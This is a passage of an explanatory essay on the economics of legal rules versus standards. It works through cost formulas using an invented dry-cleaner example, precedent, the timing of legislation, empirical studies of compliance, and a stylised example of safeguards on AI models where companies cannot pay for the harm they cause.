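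Advice is also less valuable to society when people use it to avoid tax. The dry cleaner that learned its residue was harmless saved money for itself and for society. The owner who pays $15,000 to learn about leases saves only at other taxpayers' expense, and society is worse off by the fee. Kaplow writes in the encyclopedia entry that specifying the law in detail in advance may help people evade tax, and that uncertainty may then be desirable. He also thought that a more complicated rule might pay for itself by discouraging contrived transactions, since people would spend less on devising them.

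Some rules give people little reason to cluster near a cutoff. If the tax on a lease rose in proportion to the share of the building's value that the owner gave up, shortening the lease from 50 years to 49 would save the owner almost no tax. But someone would have to value every lease.

American lawmakers have also turned to standards. In 1995 the Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships. In 2010 Congress wrote into the tax code the economic substance doctrine, which courts had developed to deny tax benefits to transactions with no real purpose apart from tax. Under both, a transaction can lose its tax benefits even if it complies with the literal words of the code.

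A standard of this kind has to distinguish avoidance from ordinary planning, and Choi (2023) argues that the purposes of tax law are not enough to do this. Taxpayers use shelters to claim benefits beyond what a provision was meant to give, but they also do so through some strategies that tax lawyers and officials widely accept. Choi proposes that courts supplement statutory purpose with either open policy judgments or fixed principles of interpretation. Policy judgments generally give better results in a particular case, while fixed principles let people plan legitimate transactions with confidence. However, tax advisers can also learn those principles in advance and may try to plan around them.

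## Precedent, new knowledge and laws that go out of date

Tax advisers learn how courts read a standard mostly from decided cases, and the dry cleaners' lawyers would too. Where a decision binds later courts, one ruling that the residue is poisonous settles the question. Other firms can look it up about as easily as an agency's list, and later courts need not investigate the residue again. The calculations for the dry cleaners so far assumed that every court starts afresh, so they overstate how much a rule saves.

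Kaplow illustrates the difference with 1,000 disputes, each costing $50,000 to work out. If every court works out the answer for itself, the total is $50m, and a legislature could spend nearly that much on a rule and still save money. If the first decision binds the other 999 courts, the rule saves only about $50,000. Precedent therefore weakens the case for a rule most where the same question recurs often, which is where that case was otherwise strongest.

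### Acting before the first ruling

A rule still helps the firms that act before any court has ruled. Kaplow writes m for their number. With binding precedent, the standard is cheaper under these conditions:

- k > e, if nobody buys advice
- k > mc + e, if everybody buys advice
- k > m(I − c_r) + e, if firms buy advice only under a rule

The result no longer depends on the total number of firms, n. The extra enforcement cost, e, appears only once because every court after the first applies the ruling as it would apply a rule. Firms that act after the ruling can get advice for what it would cost under a rule, so only the m firms that act earlier pay extra for advice or go without it.

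In the running example, a rule costs an extra $2m to write, and the first lawsuit costs an extra $100,000 under the standard. If nobody buys advice, the standard is cheaper however many firms use the process, whereas without precedent the rule paid for itself at 2,000 firms. If everybody buys advice, which costs each firm an extra $10,000 under the standard, the rule pays only if more than 190 firms act before the first ruling. If firms buy advice only under a rule, the rule makes each of them $7,000 better off, and the threshold is about 271 firms.

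Those numbers are close to the 182 and 250 in the version without precedent, but they count only the early firms. At a 1% chance of a leak, the first leak comes after about 100 drums on average. If a court ruled that same day, m would be about 100, and the standard would cost an extra $1.1m if everybody buys advice, or $0.8m if firms buy it only under a rule. Both are less than $2m, so the agency should issue the standard even if a million firms will eventually use the process.

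Courts take longer than a day to rule, and whether a rule is worth writing depends on how much longer. Suppose 100 firms take up the process each year, so that the first leak comes after about a year. If firms buy advice with or without a rule, the rule is worth writing when the court would take more than about 11 months after the leak to decide. If they buy advice only under a rule, the court would have to take more than about 21 months. With 1,000 firms a year, these thresholds fall to about one month and two months, and few lawsuits over poisoned water end that quickly. Here too, the case for a rule is stronger when the conduct is common, because more people act while the court is deciding.

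If a drum takes five years to leak, everyone who buries one in those five years acts before a court has ruled on the leak. Settlements increase the number who act without precedent, because a settled claim produces none. In the earlier example of 20,000 buried drums, only five claims reached judgment, or one for every 4,000 drums. If 4,000 firms act before the first judgment, the standard costs them $40m in extra advice, or $28m in worse decisions if they go without that advice.

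When precedent binds courts, a lower chance of leaks strengthens the case for a rule if people value advice, because the first ruling takes longer to arrive. Without precedent, a lower chance of leaks weakens the case slightly, because there are fewer lawsuits to save money on.

The formulas also assume that the first court gets the answer right. In the earlier example of how much to spend on a study, a court that weighed only one firm's interests left that firm with a loss of about $32,000. If the ruling bound 1,000 firms, their losses would total about $32m, compared with $1m under the agency's rule. A judge who knows that the ruling will bind others has reason to investigate as thoroughly as the agency, but depends largely on evidence from the two sides, and a dry cleaner and its neighbour have little reason to pay for research on behalf of the other 999 firms.

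### Waiting for facts

The example has so far assumed that anyone who pays for a study can learn the truth about the residue. Some facts can't be learned yet, however much anyone spends. Suppose researchers are following the health of workers who handled the residue and will have results in five years. A rule written today would rest partly on guesswork, while a court that hears a case in six years could use the results.

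The court's better information is a weaker argument for the standard than it seems, because the firm in that case buried its drum before the results came out and the ruling cannot change that. Firms that have yet to act will benefit from the ruling, but they would benefit just as much from a rule that the agency wrote after reading the same results. New knowledge is a reason to settle the law late, whichever body settles it, but people who act in the meantime go without guidance.

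Economists first studied the question of how long to wait for investments. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel analysed irreversible projects whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. A firm that invests as soon as the benefits exceed the costs gives up the chance to learn more first. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

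Lawmaking is similar, since the money spent on studies and negotiation is lost if the law turns out to be useless. Suppose the agency does not know whether the new dry-cleaning process will catch on. A hundred firms will adopt it this year. After that, there is a 50% chance that another 1,000 will follow and a 50% chance that something better will replace it. Leaving precedent aside, the rule saves $8,000 for each firm that would buy advice only under a rule.

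If the agency writes the rule now, it saves $0.8m this year and has an even chance of saving another $8m, for an average of $4.8m. After the $2m cost, society gains $2.8m. If the agency waits a year, it writes the rule only if the process has caught on, and the average gain is half of $6m, or $3m. Waiting is better by $0.2m, even though a rule written now would be expected to return more than twice its cost. In general, and ignoring interest, an agency in this position should wait when

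b < w × k

where b is what the rule would save during the wait and w is the chance that the rule will turn out to be useless. Here b is $0.8m and w × k is $1m. With 125 firms adopting the process in the first year instead of 100, the two would be equal.

Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied the investment argument to lawmaking in 2004. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* summarises their formal result as four conditions for delay: lawmakers cannot recover what they spend, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small. The dry-cleaning agency meets all four, but it would no longer meet the last if many firms were burying drums this year.

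Fagan and Khan add that people prepare for laws they expect. In their model, a crisis may strike at a random date. The lawmaker announces when a protective measure will take effect, and people then decide how much to spend on precautions that make the measure work better. If the measure comes later, the crisis is more likely to strike first, so people spend less. Residents who expect a sea wall to arrive too late, for example, may move away instead of repairing their houses. The lawmaker should therefore act earlier than if people's precautions were fixed. Fagan and Khan assume that the public and the lawmaker want the same thing, which is often untrue of regulated firms. A dry cleaner that expects a ban on burying waste drums, for example, might bury its drums before the ban takes effect.

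Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Maker*, treated imprecise wording as a kind of flexibility and found that the value of waiting to legislate rises with the precision of the law. A drafter who settles every detail today has more to regret if the facts change. One practical answer is to issue a standard at once and add detail later. The dry-cleaning agency could pay $0.5m for the standard now and the extra $2m for a rule only if the process spreads.

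Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses the same theory to argue against hurried bills on artificial intelligence. He points out that regulators can act now or keep the power to act once they know more. He adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, since he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, besides consumer protection and product recall powers. He replies to critics who think the risks are too high to wait that these tools already exist, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

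The theory supports him only where b is small, and his critics dispute that it is. Detection also helps only if somebody can still stop or undo the harm. A Bocconi University article on the timing of regulation gives the example of an oil project in a sensitive area. Officials can let it go ahead and keep the option of closing it later, if closing it does not cost too much. Companies can deliberately raise the cost of reversal, for instance by integrating two platforms soon after a merger, which strengthens the case for acting before they do.

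Legislators may also delay for reasons unrelated to learning. Gould and Van Loo (2025) studied why Congress passes so little law to prevent financial crises. Members think about the next election, and prevention imposes immediate costs on businesses that will organise against it. Uncertainty about future harm also gives opponents an easy argument. A legislature with these incentives will tend to wait longer than it should under the formula, and can justify the delay by citing the value of waiting.

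### Change and the right amount of detail

A rule that was sensible when lawmakers wrote it can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel during an oil shortage and did not repeal it until 1995. By then its supporters defended it mainly as a way to prevent road deaths.

Fon and Parisi add this kind of ageing to their model of how detailed a law should be, where ω is the rate at which laws go out of date. They assume that a higher ω makes any law less valuable and each added detail worth less. A higher ω therefore lowers the best level of detail, as long as the number of uses stays the same. This result follows almost directly from the assumption about detail, which earlier writers had also made.

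In a booming industry, the use of a law and the pace of change increase together. More use calls for more detail and faster change calls for less, so the best level of detail could rise or fall. In the model, the number of uses multiplies the gain from each added detail. If the number of uses doubles, lawmakers should add detail unless faster change cuts that gain by more than half.

For the dry cleaners, changes in the process limit how many firms each rule can cover. Suppose 50 firms a year adopt the process, and a new version with a different residue replaces it every three years. Over 12 years, 600 firms will need guidance, well above the 250 at which a rule broke even without precedent. But the rule has to be rewritten for each new version, so each rule covers only 150 firms and saves $1.2m, less than the $2m it cost to write.

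Fon and Parisi looked for signs that lawmakers act on this reasoning by counting the provisions on various subjects in three European civil codes and in two drafts from 2004.

| Code | Property | Torts | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1804 | 194 | 5 | 26 |
| Italy, 1865 | 278 | 5 | 26 |
| Germany, 1900 | 442 | 30 | 17 |
| Israel, draft 2004 | 232 | 54 | 14 |
| Europe, draft 2004 | none | 62 | 48 |

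The French code came soon after feudal landholding ended, when property law was unsettled. The Italian and German codes came once property law had settled, and they dealt with it at greater length. Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, had very few provisions in the nineteenth century. Fon and Parisi attribute this to industry, which was creating new kinds of accident that would soon have made detailed provisions obsolete. The drafts of 2004, written when accidents were changing more slowly, have many more tort provisions.

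This evidence is suggestive at best. Five codes are a small sample, and the number of provisions is a crude measure of detail. Fon and Parisi also expect agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to become more detailed as commerce stabilised, but its provisions fell from 26 in the French code to 14 in the Israeli draft. Only the European draft fits the prediction. Industrialisation presumably increased both the number and the variety of accidents, and in that situation their model allows either more detail or less, so a long French chapter on torts would also have been consistent with it.

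### Adapting a standard and amending a rule

Defenders of standards in fast-changing fields often say that standards adapt and that rules are hard to amend. These claims rest on different facts, so they need to be examined separately.

A standard can adapt to new circumstances without a change in wording. Anderlini, Felli and colleagues (2011) mention steamboats and railroads as early technologies that brought courts cases without precedent. Judges could apply a duty of reasonable care to a boiler explosion without waiting for a new statute. But someone still had to find out what care a boiler needed, and until then other boiler owners had to guess.

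Binding precedent makes standards less adaptable. A ruling that the dry cleaners' residue is harmless guides firms as well as a rule would, and it can go out of date in the same way. If a later study shows that the residue causes cancer, the ruling stands until someone brings a new case and a court with the power to overturn the ruling does so, whereas an agency can start revising its list as soon as it reads the study.

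How hard a rule is to amend depends largely on the body that makes it. Kaplow treats this as a choice about institutions, since a legislature that cannot revisit a subject every few years can delegate the amendments to an agency. Legislators can also write future changes into the rule, as with American income tax brackets, which rise with inflation each year without a vote.

In Fon and Parisi's model, the harder a law is to enact or amend, the less detail lawmakers should put into it. Their example is the civil code, where a change to one article may require changes to many others, so committees of experts tend to revise whole sections at once. The same legislature could reasonably put more detail into a separate statute, or into regulations that an agency can revise.

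If amendments are cheap, a rule can be worth writing even for the dry cleaners whose process changes every three years. Writing four versions from scratch over 12 years would cost $8m and save $4.8m. If the agency could update its first study for $0.5m each time, the four versions would cost $3.5m, less than they save. An agency that must consult the public and defend each revision in court may not manage it so cheaply. The same problem arises in keeping the thresholds in AI laws up to date.

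Frequent amendments also raise the cost of advice. A firm pays $5,000 to check the list once. If the agency changes the list every year, a firm that uses the process for a decade must either pay $50,000 to check it ten times or rely on a version that may no longer be the law.

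## What evidence and critics say about the model

The dry cleaner example is invented. Agencies seldom record what a rejected rule would have cost or how many people would have looked it up, so nobody can apply the formulas to a set of past laws, and the evidence is less direct. Some scholars have asked whether existing laws take the form that would be best given their costs. Others have given people precise or vague instructions and watched what they did.

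### What lawmakers have chosen

Of the four agency policies that Diver examined, he found three sensible and one too vague.

| Policy | Form | How often it came up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots retire at 60 | Simple rule | 500 to 1,000 pilots reached 60 each year in the 1980s | Sensible |
| Charters for new national banks | Standard | About 120 applications a year in the 1970s | Sensible |
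| Disability benefits | Complex rule | 1.23 million applications in 1981 | Sensible |
| Permanent residence for visitors | Standard | 90,450 applications in 1977 | Too vague |

Bank charters and disability benefits fit the model well. The Comptroller of the Currency, who approves new national banks, used a list of considerations such as a bank's earning prospects and the needs of its community. A Senate committee complained in 1980 that the Comptroller's own reviewers often disagreed with one another. Diver still thought a standard was right, because whether a new bank would fail depended on its managers, its competitors and the local economy. Staff economists had got discouraging results when they tried to predict the effects more rigorously. There were also few applications, and the procedure was cheap and informal.

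The Social Security Administration had the opposite problem. Agencies in all fifty states made the first decision on each disability claim, and about 700 independent-minded administrative judges heard appeals. In 1978 the administration introduced a grid that classifies claimants as disabled or not disabled based on their remaining physical capacity, age, education and work experience. The grid makes mistakes, but Diver thought they did little harm because they fall mostly on claimants near the borderline. A rule that misjudges 100,000 borderline claimants does far less harm than one that refuses benefits to 100,000 people who cannot move. The harm from a blunt rule therefore depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

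The age limit for airline pilots is harder to fit to the model. When the Federal Aviation Administration set the limit at 60 in 1959, it expected only 80 airline pilots to reach that age by 1962, and pilots of that age differ a great deal in health. Under the model, few and varied cases should call for a standard. But a medical panel that reviewed the limit for Congress reported in 1981 that no available test predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age. An examiner applying a standard could not have judged the pilots' fitness much better than the age limit did, and grounding them individually would have required a hearing for each. Variety favours a standard only if somebody can measure the differences when the case comes up. Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007.

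In the immigration case, the law let officials decide "in their discretion" whether people on temporary visas could stay permanently. Officials in 36 district offices made these decisions. A study by the law professor Abraham Sofaer found that the immigration service reversed more than 90% of the refusals that applicants appealed. In 1979 the service proposed a modest rule that listed six factors against an applicant and five in favour, but it withdrew the proposal in 1981, saying that nobody could foresee every relevant factor. Diver disagreed, arguing that most of the reasons officials gave for refusing people could have gone into a rule, and that with so many applications, clearer criteria would have saved work for officials, reviewers and applicants.

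Four cases are a weak test of the model. Diver chose them himself, three of them to match his three versions of the pilot rule, and he estimated most of the costs informally. He acknowledged that the stakes in the pilots' case had risen on both sides since 1959, and he decided it on the basis of a modest procedural saving. Someone else could weigh the same facts and prefer individual medical reviews.

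Diver did not claim that agencies had done the calculation, but he thought they might drift towards a good answer by changing a policy when enough people complained. That works only if the people who lose most also complain most, and well-organised groups can complain more easily than others. Television stations, for example, gained from the vague criteria that the Federal Communications Commission used to renew licences. A challenger in a large city spent about $250,000 to prepare an application, and the commission held only 17 contested hearings between 1961 and 1978. Diver thought the criteria had probably stayed vague for thirty years because the stations had more influence than viewers or would-be competitors.

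Fon and Parisi's comparison is wider but less rigorous. Besides property, torts and agency, they counted the provisions on contracts and sales. The French code has 387 and the Israeli draft 385, against 275 in the Italian code, 273 in the German and 267 in the European draft. They argue that France and Israel already had a settled commercial tradition, while the other drafters were trying to unify diverse laws and kept the text simple. But the German code also unified property and inheritance law, and it has more provisions on both than the French or Italian codes. Fon and Parisi also attribute the long chapters on inheritance to the number of cases, without counting any cases. They rightly call their historical evidence anecdotal.

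Fon and Parisi's model also predicts more detailed laws where specialised courts apply them, and they cite tax, labour and bankruptcy law as examples. The prediction rests on the assumption that expert judges get more use out of each extra detail. The opposite assumption is just as natural, since a judge who knows the field may need less instruction. Fon and Parisi say elsewhere in the article that more capable judges would justify less specific laws as the regulated world grows more complex.

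Eric Posner doubts that lawmakers weigh these costs at all. He argues that legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes, foreign statutes or the common law. Courts, in his account, look back over earlier cases and find a rule in them if the facts and results were similar, but assert a standard if the cases were few, inconsistent or hard to understand. He concludes that courts do not even act "as if" they were using Kaplow's model. But his description of courts is closer to the model than he allows. Frequent, uniform conduct produces a long run of similar cases with similar results, so a court that follows this habit will often end up with a rule where Kaplow would want one.

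### How people respond to precise and vague commands

In the model's formulas, the form of a law affects conduct only through what people know. Several experiments suggest that vague wording also affects how willing people are to comply.

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) had 1,620 American online workers move a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. Each started with 20 points, worth £1 in all, and lost a point every second until the circle crossed the line. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds, and participants knew nobody would punish them for breaking it. The task had eight versions, with about 200 people in each.

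When the light went straight from red to green, 58% waited for green. In another version the light turned yellow at nine seconds, a stage that American traffic lights do not have between red and green, and only 39% waited. The difference is 0.38 on Cohen's h, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. About as many people ran the red light in both versions, so the people who left on yellow would otherwise have waited. Leaving early gained them three seconds' worth of points, or 15 pence.

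Compliance also fell to 39% when the light stayed red but participants watched someone else move at nine seconds, and adding the yellow light did not lower it further. Watching someone obey raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. In a second study, with 1,606 people, participants disapproved less of moving early if the light was yellow.

The yellow light gave these participants an excuse. They did not lack information, because they knew what the rule said and when the light would change. If people treat vague laws the same way, precise wording has a benefit that the formulas leave out, because it removes excuses even for people who would never have paid for advice. The experiment is a limited test of the model, since nobody could buy advice and no court decided afterwards whether moving on yellow was a violation. It shows the effect of a gap in a rule but provides little evidence about settling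 the law's content later.

An earlier experiment found that wording alone mattered less. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reported that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, and different effects when they had some. Both experiments suggest that the effect of a law's form depends on what people think others do and approve of, a factor the cost formulas leave out.

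Precise instructions can also improve the quality of work. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document. The instructions were either general or detailed, did or did not mention good faith, and came with or without a review of the work. The researchers expected detailed instructions combined with a review to increase compliance but worsen performance. However, detailed instructions improved performance compared with a vague standard. The researchers limit this finding to tasks like editing, where people need information and guidance. Under the model, advice should also be valuable in such tasks.

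The form of a command can reduce the goodwill people already have. Sheppard and Cushman (2010), in *Evaluating Norms*, had Harvard law students play a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away and the recipient has no say. The instructions either urged or required giving, and set either a moral standard or a fixed minimum. Students gave less when they were required to meet a moral standard than when they were only urged to. Replacing the moral standard with a fixed minimum offset this drop only when the minimum was very high. Sheppard and Cushman had in mind a debate about whether American lawyers should have to do unpaid work for the public. The result transfers poorly to factory waste, because few owners treat their waste out of generosity.

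Korobkin had already suggested that people might depart from the economic account because of errors of judgment. One is the self-serving bias, which leads people to read unclear situations in their own favour. A manufacturer who hopes that its landfill is a "reasonable" place for waste, for example, will tend to conclude that it is. Another is the hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened.

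Hindsight mainly affects courts, because a court applying a standard already knows that the harm occurred, while an agency writing a rule in advance does not know whether it will. Suppose a dry cleaner could have spent $200,000 to prevent a 1% chance of a leak causing a $10m loss. The precaution would have cost twice the expected harm of $100,000, so skipping it was reasonable. A judge who knows that the leak happened may put the original chance at 5%, which makes the expected harm $500,000 and the dry cleaner careless. Firms that foresee this will overspend on precautions.

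Korobkin also argues that a law's form can change what people feel entitled to, and so what they want. Under a rule that gives mothers custody after a divorce, a mother enters negotiations with a right to custody and may demand a lot to give up any of it. Under a standard based on the child's best interests, neither parent starts with that right. If this effect is strong, clear rules may make some settlements harder to reach, although under the economic account they should make settlements easier.

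### Whether choosing the form is cheaper than writing the law

Posner's main objection is that a legislature could not follow the model's advice. Kaplow compares what it costs the legislature and the courts to work out a law's content, but deciding which of them should do it also has a cost. The legislature can decide by rough guesswork or by holding hearings and commissioning studies, and it should use whichever method costs less overall. But to find out which costs less, it would have to guess or study again, which leads to what Posner calls an infinite regress.

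Hearings do not solve the legislature's problem of choosing between a rule and a standard. If they collect every relevant figure, legislators will learn how harmful the conduct is, how likely the harm is and what precautions cost. Legislators could then write the rule, and making courts repeat the work would be wasteful, so no legislature would ever enact a standard. If the hearings collect only enough to compare the two forms, the legislature first needs a reason to think they are worth holding. Posner adds that legislators' prior knowledge does not solve the problem either, unless someone can explain why they would know enough to choose the form of a law but not its content.

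He does not think the regress undermines economic analysis in general. It is a bigger problem for this model than for others because the case for standards is largely that they save lawmakers work.

The best reply is that some of these figures are much cheaper to get than others. An agency can count dry cleaners from a trade register and learn what lawyers charge from a few phone calls, but finding out whether the residue is poisonous takes a $2m study. So an agency can know enough to choose between a rule and a standard before it knows what the law should require. In the dry-cleaning example without precedent, a standard is cheaper with fewer than about 182 firms and a rule is cheaper with more than 2,000, whatever the value of legal advice. An agency that counts 40 firms, or 20,000, can therefore choose without further research.

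Between those numbers the agency does need to know more, but the regress soon ends, because each further question has less money at stake and eventually a guess is good enough. With 500 firms, as before, a rule is better by $3.5m if all of them would buy advice, and a standard is better by $1.5m if none would. If the agency thinks the two equally likely and learns nothing more, it should write the rule, which gains $1m on average. A survey of the firms would prevent the $1.5m mistake half the time, so it is worth up to $750,000. If the survey costs $20,000, the agency should commission it without spending another $20,000 on deciding whether to.

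Rough estimates work less well when the cost of writing the rule is unknown. If the study of the residue might cost anything from $2m to $10m, a count anywhere from 182 to 10,000 firms is not enough to tell whether a rule or a standard would cost less. A count of past conduct is also misleading when people change their conduct to suit the law, as the owners did when they switched from sales to 99-year leases.

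The reply fails most clearly when the acts are few and each could do enormous harm. Such acts are easy to count, but the count helps little in choosing between a rule and a standard. That choice then depends on the value of advice, which depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and what it would cost to prevent. An agency has to determine largely the same facts to write a rule, so by the time it knows enough to choose, it has already done much of the work of writing one.

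### When only the firms know their costs

Hearings may never reveal some compliance costs, because firms keep them private. Each firm knows what a precaution would cost it, and firms that dislike the precaution have reason to exaggerate that cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, show that a standard can reveal this information. They leave out the research costs central to Kaplow's model and assume perfect enforcement.

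Their example is a regulator deciding whether to require banks to hold more capital, which would make the whole banking system safer. The regulator knows what the extra safety is worth but not what it costs each bank, and has to set one requirement for all. A tax on low capital would let each bank choose its capital level based on its own costs, but financial regulators seldom use such taxes. With a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before the banks act. With a standard, it announces that it will review capital levels, watches what the banks do, and then decides what to require, so banks that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust.

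The paper's example can be put in dollars. More capital at any one bank is worth $50m to the public. It costs some banks $10m and others $100m, and changing course later costs an extra $5m. Nobody knows what share of the banks have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely. A rule requiring more capital would cost an average of $55m per bank for a benefit of $50m, so the best rule requires no extra capital and produces no gain.

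Under a standard, the low-cost banks can raise their capital at once while the others wait. The regulator counts how many have done so, and if more than 55% have, it requires more capital from every bank.

- If 80% have moved, the regulator imposes the requirement. Each low-cost bank's capital brings a net gain of $40m and each high-cost bank's a net loss of $55m, so the average gain is $21m per bank.
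- If 30% have moved, the regulator requires nothing. The banks that moved early reverse course at $5m each, an average loss of $1.5m per bank.

Over all the possible shares, the standard gains about $7.6m per bank.

Each bank treats its own cost as a clue to the other banks' costs. With these figures, a low-cost bank puts the chance of a strict requirement at about 70%, and a high-cost bank puts it at about 20%. Each does what it expects the regulator to demand, and so reveals its cost. A bank would gain nothing by pretending to have a different cost, because no single small bank can change the count.

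The standard's advantage grows with the regulator's uncertainty. If the share of low-cost banks is likely to be near half, the gain falls to about $4.6m per bank. The gain disappears if changing course costs more than the $10m that a low-cost bank pays to comply, because the regulator learns nothing unless low-cost banks move first while the others wait. It also depends on what banks expect of one another, since with the same figures all of them might wait, and the standard would then do no better than the rule.

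A single large firm behaves differently because it knows the regulator is watching only that firm. If the regulator took waiting as a sign of high costs and responded with a lenient requirement, a low-cost firm would wait too. In Kotowski and colleagues' model, the firm's first move never separates low-cost firms from high-cost ones.

By waiting, the firm may also be able to make a strict requirement too expensive to impose. Suppose a precaution is worth $75m and the regulator is almost certain that it would cost the firm $10m at the start. If the firm does nothing, and adding the precaution later costs an extra $70m, the regulator will compare $80m of costs with $75m of benefits and not require it. A rule issued at the start would have been better, with a net gain of $65m, because the regulator would have committed itself before the firm did.

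A standard can still be better for a single firm if changing course costs a moderate amount, between $10m and $25m with these figures. The firm takes the precaution at first because it fears the regulator would take inaction as a sign of low costs and impose a strict requirement. The regulator then sets a lenient one. A high-cost firm drops the precaution, while a low-cost firm keeps it because dropping it would cost more than continuing. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest combining a rule with a standard. The rule could forbid the weakest level of precaution at the outset, and the regulator could choose among the remaining levels after seeing what firms did.

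## Rare decisions with very high stakes

Ten decisions may be enough to justify a rule if the stakes of each are very high. The break-even numbers for the dry cleaners ran from about 182 firms to 2,000, but a dry cleaner with one drum of residue could waste tens of thousands of dollars at most. A large company deciding whether to release a new product can waste hundreds of millions of dollars or do billions of dollars of harm.

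### Where the stakes enter the formulas

The value of advice, I, appears in only one of the three dry-cleaning formulas, the one for firms that would learn the law if it were a rule but not if it were a standard. A larger I therefore strengthens the argument for a rule only among those firms.

These figures are invented for illustration. Companies will release ten powerful AI models over the next few years. A safeguard costs $300m per model. One of the ten models would cause $5bn of expected harm without the safeguard, and the other nine are harmless. For now, the example assumes that every company pays in full for the harm it does, and it ignores the cost of lawsuits.

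A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous spends $300m on the safeguard, because going without it has an expected cost of $500m. A company that can tell spends the $300m only one time in ten, or $30m on average. Advice that settles the question is therefore worth $270m per decision.

Suppose a company can find out for $10m how a rule treats its model, while nobody can predict how a court would apply the standard. All ten companies install the safeguard under the standard. The rule saves each of them $260m on average, or $2.6bn in total, so it is worth writing if its extra promulgation cost is below $2.6bn, which would pay for 1,300 studies like the one of the dry cleaners' residue.

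Now suppose that companies can learn what the standard requires for $50m. They all pay, since the answer is worth $270m to each, and they avoid the same unnecessary safeguards as under the rule. The rule saves each company only the $40m difference in the price of advice, so it is worth writing only if its extra promulgation cost is below $400m. Every $1m added to the price of advice under the standard adds $10m to the value of the rule, until the price reaches $270m and companies stop buying.

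Larger possible harm makes advice more valuable only up to $3bn. Above that point, a company that pays in full for harm installs the safeguard whenever it is unsure. If the harm from a dangerous model rose from $5bn to $500bn, the company would still install the safeguard needlessly on the nine in ten models that are harmless, and advice would still save it $270m. At $2bn, an uninformed company would go without the safeguard and expect to lose $200m, so advice that cut its expected costs to $30m would be worth $170m.

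### One inquiry or ten

Both break-even figures assume that one inquiry settles the question for all ten models. If each model needs its own $50m inquiry, the rule costs $100m more than the standard. Under the standard, the ten companies spend $500m on inquiries. Under the rule, the agency spends that $500m, and the companies still pay $10m each to learn how the rule treats them. A hundred models would widen the gap, because each would need its own inquiry. The agency would also have to study models before companies had finished building them, including some that are never released.

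A rule can still help if part of the question is the same for all ten. A company may be unsure how dangerous its model is and how much danger a court will accept, but only the danger of the model varies between companies. The agency could set one rule requiring the safeguard if a specified test puts the chance of a major accident above one in a thousand, and leave each company to run the test for $50m. The ten companies would then spend $500m on tests and, on average, $300m on one safeguard. Without that rule, if nobody could guess how a court would interpret the test results, all ten would install the safeguard at a total cost of $3bn. Setting the acceptable level of danger in advance could therefore save up to $2.2bn.

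### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Few companies could pay for the harm from the largest disasters. Suppose a company can pay only $1bn, and a dangerous model without the safeguard is certain to do $5bn of harm. If the company does not know whether its model is dangerous, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing $1bn without the safeguard. Its expected loss of $100m is less than the safeguard's $300m cost, so it skips the safeguard. If it knows the model is dangerous, it installs the safeguard to avoid losing $1bn.

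| | Company pays in full | Company pays at most $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without advice | Installs the safeguard | Skips it |
| Value of advice to the company | $270m | $70m |
| Value of advice to society | $270m | $470m |

In the second column, advice cuts the company's average cost from $100m to $30m, and society's from $500m to $30m. Advice is worth $400m more to society than to the company because society's costs include the average loss that victims would bear without compensation. If advice under the standard cost $100m, the company would not buy it, although society would gain $370m from the purchase.

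The case for a rule is stronger than before, provided that companies act on what they learn. If advice about the rule costs $10m and nobody can predict the standard, society gains $460m per decision from having the rule, or $4.6bn over ten decisions.

A company may not install a safeguard, even on a model it knows to be dangerous, if the harm is unlikely as well as large. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of doing $100bn of harm, or $5bn on average. A company that can pay only $1bn expects to lose $50m by releasing the model, so it will not spend $300m on a safeguard. Like the dry cleaner worth $1m, it would gain nothing from advice, and a rule backed only by damages would not change its conduct. A company would install the safeguard on a model it knew to be dangerous only if it had more than $6bn to lose, and on a model it was unsure about only if it had more than $60bn to lose.

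*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this weakness of liability in general terms. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100m considering whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of losses, but the utility can lose only its $100m, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without. If it builds the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

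The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $30m precaution cuts the chance of a $5bn accident from 10% to 5%, and the firm has $400m. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm 5% of $400m, or $20m, so the firm doesn't take it. Under negligence, the precaution frees the firm from liability, which saves it 10% of $400m, or $40m, so the firm takes it. This works only if the firm knows how much care the law requires. In Shavell's model it does, but under an unpredictable standard it may not.

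Insurance could fill the gap, but firms that could not pay full damages have little reason to buy it. Four-fifths of the premium on a $5bn policy would cover losses that a company with $1bn in assets would never have to pay. In Shavell's model, firms with few assets therefore buy no insurance, even if they dislike risk.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but how well that worked would depend on what insurers could observe. If they could check cheaply whether a company had installed a safeguard, they would charge less when it had, which would give the company the right incentive. Some precautions are harder to observe. An insurer may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, and once insured, the utility has less reason to train them well.

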